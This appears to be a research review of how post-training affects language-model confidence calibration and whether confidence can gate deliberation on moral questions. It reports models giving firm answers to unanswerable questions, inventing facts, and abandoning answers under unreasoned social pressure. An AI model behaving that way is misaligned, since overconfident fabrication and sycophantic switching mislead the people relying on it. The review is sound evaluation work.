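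In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the same post-trained model, Qwen3-4B, with three different methods on identical data from seven tasks, including trivia, commonsense questions and arithmetic. The methods were supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss to train a model to reproduce given answers; GRPO; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

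| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract reports that GRPO and DPO degraded confidence, but both lowered calibration error (ECE), and only DPO lowered the average AUROC. The largest drop under DPO was on arithmetic, from 0.773 to 0.629. The starting model had already finished post-training with GRPO, so the experiment can't show what a first round does to a fresh model. With the same data, supervised training gave much more reliable confidence than GRPO or DPO. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared.

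### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat format also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models questions with one of the four options as the answer, then asked how likely that answer was to be correct. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

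Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would be expected to produce the opposite pattern.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This reduced ECE by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. However, three-quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so lowering confidence on all answers would tend to reduce ECE. They don't report AUROC, and their plots show no clear difference between the effect on right answers and the effect on wrong ones. The results therefore don't show that this step helps a gate find errors.

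### Answering the unanswerable

Some questions have no definite answer, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing facts or answers that depend on personal viewpoint. A model passes if it declines to answer or points out the uncertainty.

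Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models, compared with the instruction-tuned models they were made from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. Letting one of these models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

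A second comparison used the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Supervised training and DPO generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers teaches a model to give a definite answer even when it shouldn't.

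This is a problem once a gate has escalated a case. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer. When a moral case is missing a crucial fact, deliberation could replace a hesitant fast answer with a firm one based on an invented fact. A system could look for doubt in the reasoning as well as in the final answer, but counting doubt in the reasoning also produced more false alarms. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

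### Evidence that post-training helps

Sharma and Chopra argue that advanced post-training produces a useful entropy signal. On 198 graduate-level science questions, the average entropy of right and wrong answers differed by 0.72 to 0.82 standard deviations in three models with such training. The difference was only 0.19 in Llama 3.3 70B, which they treat as a model without it. If the entropy scores were normally distributed, the AUROCs would be about 0.70 to 0.72 for the three models and 0.55 for Llama.

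But these are different models from different developers, so something other than post-training could explain the contrast. Something else could also explain why Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models when they predicted lifespans. Sharma and Chopra also measured entropy over a first round of reasoning of up to 8,192 tokens. A system could use that entropy to decide when to stop deliberating, but not whether to start, because the first round has already happened.

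Their result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning destroys every confidence signal. The models Xie and colleagues tested also had average AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81, although nearly all modern models finish training with reinforcement learning. After post-training, confidence scores can still rank answers well enough to be useful, even when the scores themselves are badly scaled.

### Repairs and their costs

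Xie and colleagues propose a round of supervised training after reinforcement learning. For arithmetic and trivia, they trained on the model's own reasoning, keeping only samples that reached the right answer. On arithmetic, this raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

They then used confidence to decide when the model should look up a document before answering trivia questions, much as an escalation gate decides when to deliberate. In the starting model, most scores were close to zero or one, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25.0% to 30.6%. After the repair, the same change increased it from 1.6% to 83.5%. When each version looked up documents for about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by similar amounts, 7.9 and 8.3 points, so the main benefit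 of the repair was control over how often the system escalated.

RLCR, an earlier method that Ma and colleagues tested for comparison, adds calibration to the reward. It subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from the reward for correctness, so overstating confidence lowers the average reward. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.20. RLCR brought the average ECE on the mathematics tests down to 0.139 and raised the AUROC of stated confidence to 0.753, but it also lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that the two goals conflict, because changes that raise accuracy in an overconfident model also tend to raise its confidence.

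Their own method rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, and each reward affects only its own part of the text. The target for confidence combines whether the answer was right with the share of sampled answers that were right. If five of eight answers are right and both parts have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. Average ECE fell to 0.128, and accuracy, at 60.8%, was about the same as after ordinary GRPO.

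Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, use a probe that reads the model's activations between its reasoning and its answer. They sample the model's responses to trivia questions, replace the confidence stated in each with the probe's score, and fine-tune the base version of the model on the edited text. In one response, the model answered with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so they changed the 85% to 66%. On three factual datasets not used in training, fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-14B's average ECE from 0.542 to 0.113 and raised its AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783.

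This repair doesn't catch errors that the model makes consistently. When Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, the probe's score still averaged 0.67, and every other confidence signal tested was about as high or higher.

Van Niekerk and colleagues train a model without an answer key. They sample ten chains of thought per question, rank them by the model's confidence in the final answer, and train the model to prefer the confident ones. Results were mixed. With a separate reward model, Gemma 2 2B's ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.051 on easy science questions but rose slightly on both arithmetic tests.

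| Repair | What it costs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training after reinforcement learning (Xie and colleagues) | Labelled answers and another training run; trivia accuracy fell by 1.7 points | One 4-billion-parameter model, on the same seven tasks that supplied its training data |
| Brier penalty in the reward (RLCR, as tested by Ma and colleagues) | Checkable answers; 0.9 points of accuracy in mathematics compared with GRPO when both state their confidence, 3.9 compared with GRPO when it does not | Qwen3-8B, mathematics and programming |
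| Separate rewards for answer and confidence (Ma and colleagues) | Checkable answers and eight samples per problem; little or no average loss of accuracy | Qwen3-8B, mathematics and programming |
| Self-distillation from activations (Xi and colleagues) | Access to the model's internals, labelled answers, 20 samples per question and a new probe for each model | Two models of up to 14 billion parameters, factual and multiple-choice questions |
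| The model's own confidence as the reward (van Niekerk and colleagues) | Ten samples per training question | Three small models, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions |
| Presenting the answer as the user's (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | One extra call, no retraining | Six open models on factual and mathematical questions; GPT-5.2 on exam questions |

### From factual to moral confidence

These calibration measurements come from questions with known correct answers. Applying them to moral verdicts is an inference, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the overconfidence they found also appears in more subjective tasks.

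One reason to expect it is that preference training shapes moral answers directly. A rater who compares two replies about a family secret may choose the one with the better verdict, and the training then rewards that verdict whether or not any fact supports it. DPO's formula shows what this could do to a contested case. Suppose that a model chooses between verdicts A and B, and that 60% of raters prefer A. DPO fits the model so that

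σ(β × ln(new odds of A / old odds of A)) = 0.6

where σ turns any number into a probability and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. With β = 0.1, the odds of A grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began evenly split would give A a probability of 0.98. One that began at 0.6, exactly matching the raters, would end at 0.99. The preference data would have recorded the disagreement accurately, and the model would still have become almost certain.

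This is the theoretical optimum for a choice between two fixed verdicts, and training may stop well short of it. Raters may also prefer replies that set out both sides, in which case training would make such replies more likely. That fits the improvement in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found after Tülu's supervised and preference training. A model trained this way might seem suitably unsure in conversation but put nearly all its probability on one option when it has to answer with a single letter.

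The repairs don't transfer easily to moral cases either. Most require known correct answers. Rewarding a model for its own confidence avoids that requirement, but it would reinforce whatever verdict the model already favoured, including a confident error. Presenting a verdict as the user's might invite flattery when the user plainly has a view. Supervised training looks the easiest to adapt, because an operator could train on individual annotators' verdicts instead of majority labels. However, this would calibrate the model only to how often people give each verdict.

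Researchers could test the inference on models such as Tülu 3, which have checkpoints available from each stage of training. They could give every checkpoint the same moral cases, each already judged by many people. Comparing the model's probabilities with those people's verdicts would show whether calibration gets worse. Comparing its confidence on settled and contested cases would show whether a gate could still separate the two.

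## Are models less sure on hard moral cases?

An escalation gate can pick out contested moral cases only if the model is less sure about them than about easy ones. Experiments on this seem to conflict, since models in some are less sure where people disagree, while models in others are almost never unsure.

### Clear and ambiguous dilemmas

In an early large test, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, a survey called MoralChoice (*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, 2023). Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In the 687 clear scenarios, most annotators agreed that one action was better. For example, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or speed up and hit them. In the 680 ambiguous scenarios, both actions have serious drawbacks. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help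 her die.

The researchers asked every question in six forms, combining three templates with two orders of the actions. They sampled ten answers to each form for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones, and treated the share of answers that chose an action as its probability. They averaged these probabilities over the six forms and computed the entropy. An 80/20 split between two actions has an entropy of 0.72 bits.

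Most models usually chose the better action in clear scenarios and were very uncertain in ambiguous ones, which is the pattern a gate depends on. But seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude, strongly favored one action in most ambiguous scenarios, with an average entropy of about 0.7 bits. Six of the smallest models were uncertain even in the clear scenarios.

A confidence threshold can still be a useful trigger for deliberate reasoning when a model splits its probability about 80 to 20 on ambiguous cases. If the same model puts nearly all its probability on one action in clear cases, a threshold of 0.9 would separate many of the ambiguous cases from the clear ones. How well it separates them depends on how much the scores overlap, which the averages don't show.

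Models were sometimes confident but wrong on the clear scenarios. In a few of these scenarios, at least seven of the 28 models gave a probability of 75% or more to the action that annotators rejected. These scenarios often involved sport or games, such as faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the models' uncertainty on ambiguous cases. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, the researchers recorded a probability of 0.5, so a refusal counted as complete indecision. They also wrote or generated the ambiguous scenarios to be difficult instead of selecting them for measured disagreement among people, so the survey's dilemmas may not be the ones that divide people most.

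### Doubt within a wording and between wordings

A model can have high entropy because it is undecided however the question is asked, or because it is sure of one answer under one wording and of the opposite answer under another. Scherrer and colleagues separate the two. With equal weight on each wording, their measures satisfy

overall entropy = average entropy within each wording + divergence between wordings

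They call the first term on the right QF-E. One minus the second term is QF-C, or question-form consistency. The arithmetic is the same as for an ensemble, with question wordings in place of networks.

In the case of the mother who asks for help to die, suppose a model gives refusal a probability of 0.95 in three wordings and 0.05 in the other three. The overall entropy is one bit, as with two confident networks that contradict each other, but only 0.29 bits arise within the wordings, so consistency is also 0.29. A gate that scores one fast answer under one prompt would measure a confidence of 0.95 and accept the answer.

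Both kinds of doubt occurred among the small models that wavered on clear scenarios. Three from OpenAI were fairly certain within each wording of a question but inconsistent across wordings, partly because their answers depended on the order of the options. Those from Google and BigScience, a research collaboration that releases open models, were consistent across wordings but uncertain in each one. An ordinary confidence signal would detect this uncertainty but not the OpenAI models' inconsistency.

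The firm models (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) largely shared their clear preferences on ambiguous cases, with correlations of at least 0.75 between every pair. All four leaned strongly towards refusing the mother's request. An ensemble of these models would therefore have shown little disagreement, even though the cases were ambiguous.

Scherrer and colleagues suggest that the models learned these leanings from training on human preferences and then applied them to ambiguous cases. This would fit the earlier calculation in which preference training turned a 60/40 split among raters into near certainty. But the models with firm leanings also differed from the others in size and developer, so the survey can't isolate the cause.

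### Newer models have firmer preferences

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on lightly edited versions of 302 of the ambiguous scenarios. They used the same six forms and ten samples of each. One action in each scenario breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive".

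In 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5. Most developers' newer releases gave that action a lower probability than their older ones did, often below 0.25. The widespread uncertainty seen in 2023 had largely disappeared. The main test ran with reasoning switched off, but switching it on made only a marginal difference.

The researchers also gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people and sorted the results by whether answers were mostly for the rule, mostly against it, or close to even. GPT-4o mini's answers fell into the same category as people's on 13 scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did on 10. The sample of people was small and mostly European. A mismatch could mean that the model was firm where people were divided or that it favoured the other side.

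These results alone don't show that a gate would fail on newer models, because Sauter and Schirmer tested no clear cases, and the models might be even firmer on those. But a threshold that separated clear from ambiguous cases in 2023 would probably misclassify many more ambiguous cases as clear now.

### Nine dimensions of the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine experiment collected people's choices about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on similar cases. It used 1,000 generated scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, including the number of people saved, their age, their social status, and whether the car has to swerve.

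Each model had to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". The researchers began its reply with the word "Case" and read the probabilities of the two numbers. If p is the larger probability, they define confidence as

(2p − 1)²

which is 0 for an even choice, 0.36 at p = 0.8 and 0.81 at p = 0.95.

Confidence varied more between models than between dimensions. Most Gemma models were confident and most Llama models fairly unsure, regardless of dimension. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are divided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course, whereas most models were about equally confident on both.

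This is discouraging for a gate. A single threshold for all models would tend to accept Gemma's answers and escalate Llama's, regardless of the case. Setting a separate threshold for each model would fix that, but the link between a model's confidence and the kind of question would still be weak. However, the study compares averages over 1,000 scenarios, so a model could still be less sure of the hardest cases within each dimension. It also included no model with more than about 70 billion parameters.

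Kwon and colleagues also report mutual information, which sounds like the measure of disagreement within an ensemble. The formula looks the same, but they average over scenarios instead of over networks:

mutual information = H(average p over scenarios) − average of H(p) over scenarios

Here p is the probability of one of the two numbered cases. If a model gives Case 1 a probability of 0.95 in one scenario and 0.05 in another, the mutual information is 0.71 bits, although the model is confident about both. Mutual information measures how much choices vary across a set of scenarios. It has no value for a single scenario, so a gate can't escalate a scenario based on it. A gate could use the entropy of each choice, H(p), instead.

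### Does dropout improve moral judgment or only add noise?

The same study left dropout switched on in the attention layers while the models answered. The researchers then measured how far each model's preferences were from people's on all nine dimensions. Each preference is the average effect of a feature, such as being young, on the chance of being spared. The distance is

L = √( Σ (human effect − model effect)² )

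At a dropout rate of 10%, the distance fell in 24 of the 32 models, rose in seven and stayed the same in one.

| Model | Distance without dropout | Distance with 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.703 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.300 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.312 | 1.289 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 1.066 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.170 | 1.291 |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing overconfidence can bring models closer to human preferences. But noise alone could produce much of this improvement. Suppose that being young raises a person's chance of being spared by 40 percentage points in human choices and by 80 points in a model's. If coin tosses replace a quarter of the model's choices, the effect of being young shrinks to 60 points, which halves the gap with humans even though the model has learned nothing about age.

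The same holds for all nine dimensions together. Let h be the list of human effects and m the list of model effects, and suppose that noise multiplies every model effect by k. The squared distance is then ‖h − km‖², and it begins to fall as k drops below 1 whenever

‖m‖² > h · m

This is always true if the model's preferences are stronger overall than people's. Noise increases the gap only on dimensions where the model favours the same side as people but no more strongly than they do.

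Several results fit this explanation. In Qwen3-8B, dropout reduced biases about fitness, gender and social status. Elsewhere it moved some preferences about age and species further from people's, as noise would if the model's preferences were not exaggerated to begin with. In a check with three annotators on 100 questions, dropout lowered the mean squared error of Qwen3-1.7B from 0.369 to 0.263. A model that always gave each option a 50% probability would have scored 0.25 or less.

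Qwen3-8B tended to save the smaller group without dropout but favoured the larger one with it. Shrinking a preference towards zero can't explain this reversal, so dropout must have done something else to this model. A useful control would mix random answers into each model's original output and check whether the distance falls by as much.

Dropout also left the average entropy of individual choices almost unchanged. It may still have added noise, because dropout can flip a choice while leaving the model just as confident in the new one. A gate that measures confidence on a single run would therefore miss these flips. To detect them, an operator would have to run the same case several times and compare the answers.

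### Offering a way not to choose

A forced choice may hide doubt that a model would express if it could. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this with a choice between two patients who need the only available kidney and who differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When respondents had to choose a patient, the less popular choice made up 17.3% of human responses but 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's. This compares differences between many people with repeated answers from one model, so it is little evidence of how sure any one person was.

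The more direct test added the option to flip a coin. People used it in most scenarios, while models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing a patient: saying that both deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the two are too similar, or that more information is needed. The new wording affected some models, but indecision remained rare.

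Fine-tuning made models more hesitant, but often not in the cases where people hesitated. The researchers trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who could flip a coin instead of choosing, then tested the models on further decisions by the same people. Qwen-3-14B's accuracy at predicting the human response, including coin flips, rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. None of the four models flipped the coin before training. Afterwards they did so often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

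Those error rates are partly unavoidable, because the prompt described the patients but not the person deciding, and two people can react differently to the same pair. A simple decision tree trained on the same data reached only 64.4%. Still, a gate that escalated only when the fine-tuned model chose to flip a coin would miss most cases where a person had hesitated.

A later study by some of the same researchers seems to show the opposite. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to allocate a kidney between a patient with no history of harmful behaviour and one whose heavy drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the illness. They tested seven of the models both with and without reasoning. The options were to choose either patient or decide randomly. Most people (67.6%) chose the first patient. Most models decided randomly almost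 every time, and those with reasoning chose the first patient in only 9.4% of responses.

A more important difference than wording is that the patients in the later study are identical except for their past behaviour, so that is the only reason to prefer one. The models rated it unfair to decide on that basis (5.6 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people). In their chains of thought, the models usually acknowledged the second patient's responsibility, then set it aside in the name of equal treatment. Different wording doesn't explain the conflict, because the result held when the option was "flip a coin".

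Choosing at random can therefore reflect a firm judgment that a lottery is fair, as it did here, rather than doubt. A gate that treated "decide randomly" as indecision would have sent nearly every case to deliberation, while one based on agreement among repeated answers would have accepted nearly all of them without it. Deliberation would have changed few answers, because reasoning, if anything, made models choose the lottery more often.

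An option that plainly means "I can't tell" avoids this ambiguity, but models don't always take it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about preferences that couldn't be answered from the information given. Adding an explicit option for uncertainty stopped models from making unfounded assumptions in some settings but not others.

### Comparing probabilities with human votes

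Annotators' votes allow a finer test than a split into clear and ambiguous cases. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) used Scruples, a collection of everyday moral situations judged by many people. In one part of Scruples, annotators chose the less ethical action in each of 10,000 pairs. The researchers compared these votes with the probabilities that GPT-4o and three small open models gave to the two answers.

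They scored the match with cross-entropy. If a share q of people chose an action and the model gave it a probability p, the loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

A lower loss is better. A model that always answered 50/50 would score ln 2, or 0.693, whatever the votes.

| Model | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.669 | Not fine-tuned |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
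| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |
| Always 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, all three open models' initial probabilities matched the votes less well than a constant 50/50 prediction would have. Two of the models were still worse than 50/50 after fine-tuning on human judgments. The paper's text gives Mistral's loss after fine-tuning as 0.670, but the percentage change in its table matches 0.700. Fine-tuning helped more on a second set of longer stories from an internet forum, where Llama's loss fell from 0.853 to 0.601, but older and smaller language models trained on Scruples had lower cross-entropy.

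GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret because it had the lowest cross-entropy before fine-tuning but the worst score on a second measure of how well the probabilities fit the votes. Senthilkumar and colleagues attribute this to the model putting about 90% of the probability on one option regardless of the scenario.

One pair of actions shows how the standard of correctness matters. Annotators compared posting amateur work on a piano forum with being angry with a boyfriend for his distrust, and 80% thought the anger was less ethical. OpenAI's model gave that answer a probability of 99.8%, while Llama gave it only 24.6%. By majority vote, only OpenAI's model was right. But measured against the annotators' 80/20 split, its loss was slightly worse than Llama's (about 1.24 versus 1.18), because it gave almost no probability to the minority view.

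A low average loss would show that a model's probabilities resemble votes overall, but not whether the model is less confident on the pairs that divide people. The study doesn't report that relationship. When probabilities are polarised, as GPT-4o's are, confidence can't vary much from pair to pair.

### The same model as adviser and judge

Whether a model takes sides also depends on its role. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions without a consensus answer, including 143 moral dilemmas, and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three open models. When answering directly, a model could reason first, then agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. When judging, it read a short case for each side and named a winner or declared a tie. In a third setting, two copies of the model debated and another copy judged the result.

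Models were generally most neutral when they answered directly. All five models became less neutral on every dataset when they judged two competing cases. Debate also reduced neutrality on moral dilemmas. When a judge instead scored each case separately from 0 to 10, with equal scores counted as neutral, the results for moral dilemmas varied by model.

A model could think a moral question debatable and still prefer one essay as better argued, because the instructions asked judges to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. But in the debates, the share of ties depended mostly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models had debated. This suggests the judges had their own tendencies to take sides.

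Radharapu and colleagues also found that judges with more consistent verdicts matched human votes less well. This follows almost automatically from how they chose the questions. Where they had vote counts, they generally kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% support, so a consistent verdict was bound to differ from the votes. Because the collection has no clear questions for comparison, it can't show whether the models were less sure on the hard ones.

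In a preliminary test without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o usually picked a side. An operator who uses the answer "debatable" as a signal to deliberate therefore has to include it as an option, and can't assume that a model that hesitates when giving advice will also hesitate when judging.

### Questions that divide legal annotators

The most encouraging evidence comes from *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models were given 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and asked 14 questions about each. One question was whether the opinion follows the text of a law or its purpose, and another was whether it treats law as inherently moral. The models could answer A, B or "Unknown/Hard to Say".

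Three annotators with legal training had answered the same questions, and pairs of them agreed 69% of the time on average. All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. The models also tended to struggle with the same questions as people, such as whether an opinion favours formal or substantive equality.

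The models may have detected a lack of evidence rather than likely disagreement between people. Three annotators choosing from three possible answers can all differ only if one of them chooses "hard to say", and in such cases the opinion may offer too little evidence. Comparing cases with the same number of "hard to say" votes would separate the two explanations.

The task is also descriptive, because models judge which philosophy an opinion reflects rather than whether the justice was right. Recognising that a text is hard to classify may be easier than doubting one's own moral verdict. For seven of the ten models, the most common disagreement with an annotator was choosing "hard to say" where the person had picked a side. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, it was picking the opposite side. A gate based on the "hard to say" option would not catch these opposite-side disagreements.

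### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things under the name of uncertainty.

| Study | Models | Sign of doubt | Less sure on hard cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | 28, up to 2023 | Spread of sampled choices | Most were; several leading models had firm preferences |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 22, up to GPT-5.1 | Spread of sampled choices | Firmer than in 2023; no clear cases for comparison |
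| Kwon and colleagues | 32 open models | Token probability | Little difference between moral dimensions |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Nine, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Choosing a coin flip | Rarely used the option |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 12, up to 2026 | Choosing a lottery | Often chosen, but as a firm verdict |
| Senthilkumar and colleagues | GPT-4o and three small models | Token probability | Poor match with votes; no direct test |
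| Radharapu and colleagues | Five, up to GPT-4o | "Debatable" or a tie | Depends on the role; no clear cases |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ten from 2026 | "Hard to say" | Yes, in all ten |

Separating the signals resolves much of the conflict. "Debatable" and "hard to say" are themselves answers, and a model can choose one with a probability of 0.99. Token probabilities and repeated samples measure how strongly the model favors whichever answer it gives. The two signals can point in opposite directions, as they do in the kidney lottery. An operator could use both, escalating when the model chooses an answer that expresses uncertainty or when it is split between the other options.

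Sampling one model repeatedly also reveals less uncertainty than comparing several models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek's model gave the same verdict every time in 86.6% of scenarios, and another model did so in 96.1%. But any two of the four models tested agreed on only 63% to 77% of scenarios.

None of the moral studies in the table asked models to state their confidence as a number. Evidence from school-type grading suggests that this could help, though more for some models than others. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compared models' confidence in scoring decisions where human raters agreed and where they split. Claude Haiku's average confidence fell from 0.909 when raters agreed to 0.833 when they split, GPT Nano's from 0.824 to 0.769, and Gemini Lite's only from 0.994 to 0.980. If confidence below 0.8 triggered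 deliberation, a decision with average confidence would trigger it only for GPT Nano, and only when raters split. Each model would therefore need its own threshold, and grading is quite different from moral judgment.

The available signals limit what researchers can test on current frontier models. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) collected token probabilities from GPT-5.2 and four other models, but left out Claude because its interface doesn't return them. It also switched reasoning off because the researchers couldn't extract the probabilities after deliberation. Switching reasoning off matters less for a gate, which scores the fast answer anyway.

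*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) shows what a finer test might look like. It varies a dilemma in steps and records how often each model, including GPT-5.4, gives a given verdict at each step. In one scenario, a smart-home assistant can recommend a more expensive product. This is plausibly helpful when the price difference is small and harms the customer when it is large, so a useful confidence signal should be high at both ends and lower in between. Most models recommended the product less often as the price difference grew, but Llama and Mistral hardly changed. GPT-5.4's recommendation rate fell until the fourth step but rose at the fifth, where the harm to the customer was greatest. With only three scenarios, the study can't show how common such reversals are.

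## Do confident moral answers survive rewording, pressure and a second model?

A model that gives a fast answer with a confidence of 0.95 will skip deliberation under almost any confidence threshold. It should skip deliberation only if it would give the same answer after an irrelevant change to the question, such as a rewording or a remark about what other people chose. When researchers made such changes to moral questions, models often changed answers they had given confidently.

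### Pressure that adds no reasons

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, the collection of short moral test questions, and its labels served as the right answers. After recording a model's first answer, the researchers asked again with a note in front of the question. In the strongest notes, they claimed that leading experts or nearly all respondents had chosen a particular option, but gave no reason for the choice. For every question, one version of the note pointed towards the labelled answer and another away from it.

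The table shows how often a strong misleading note made a model abandon an answer that had matched the label. It pools results from the seven models whose token probabilities the researchers could read.

| Probability of the first answer | Factual answers abandoned | Moral answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
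| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

On factual questions, these seven models were much less likely to abandon confident answers than doubtful ones. On moral questions, they abandoned their most confident answers twice as often as their least confident. Across all confidence levels, they abandoned an average of 39% of factual answers and 44% of moral ones. For high-confidence answers, the rate was half the average on factual questions but only slightly below it on moral questions.

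The analysis is exploratory. A significance test of the gap above 0.9, with six models, gave p = 0.078, which does not meet the usual 0.05 threshold. The models also differ greatly. Llama 3.2 1B abandoned 11.5% of its moral answers and Llama 3.2 3B abandoned 67.9%, so the rate in each row depends partly on which models' answers are in it.

Giving way can also be the right response. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer and believes that experts are right 95% of the time. If the experts disagree with it, the odds shift from nine to one against their option to about two to one in favour, and the model should switch. But that reasoning applies to facts at least as well as to morals, so it doesn't explain why confidence protected only the factual answers.

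### What if the labels carried no information?

Before any note, the models matched the label on 69.1% of factual items but only 50.3% of moral ones, which is about chance with two balanced options. GPT-4o scored 48.6%.

GPT-4o's chance-level score is hard to believe as a measure of moral ability, and it suggests that something in the set-up broke the link between the model's answers and the labels. In Machidon and colleagues' study, three newer models matched the annotators' majority on almost nine in ten ETHICS items, although that standard differs from the benchmark's own labels. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even models of GPT-3's generation had shown some promise on ETHICS at predicting how people respond.

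Kim and Flanigan's counts imply that at least seven of the nine models agreed on 1,349 of the 2,000 moral items. If each model had guessed at random, that many would have agreed on about 360. Yet the models' answers to those 1,349 items matched the label only 51% of the time, compared with 78% for the factual items on which they agreed. The models shared some basis for answering that was unrelated to the labels.

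Converting the items to a two-option format may have mixed up which option each label referred to, or the models may all have tended to choose the same letter. The labelled answer was A in half of the items, so a model that always chose A would score 50%. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

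The doubt undermines the paper's main conclusion. On factual questions, models followed helpful notes more often than misleading ones (40.2% and 31.8%). On moral questions, they followed both about equally often (36.8% and 37.1%), which Kim and Flanigan interpret as blindness to the direction of moral pressure. But both moral percentages count the same event, in which a note endorses the option the model did not choose and the model switches to it. If the labels are unrelated to the answers, then

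P(switch | first answer matches the label) = P(switch | first answer does not match it)

The two rates would be equal even for a model that was excellent at telling good moral advice from bad.

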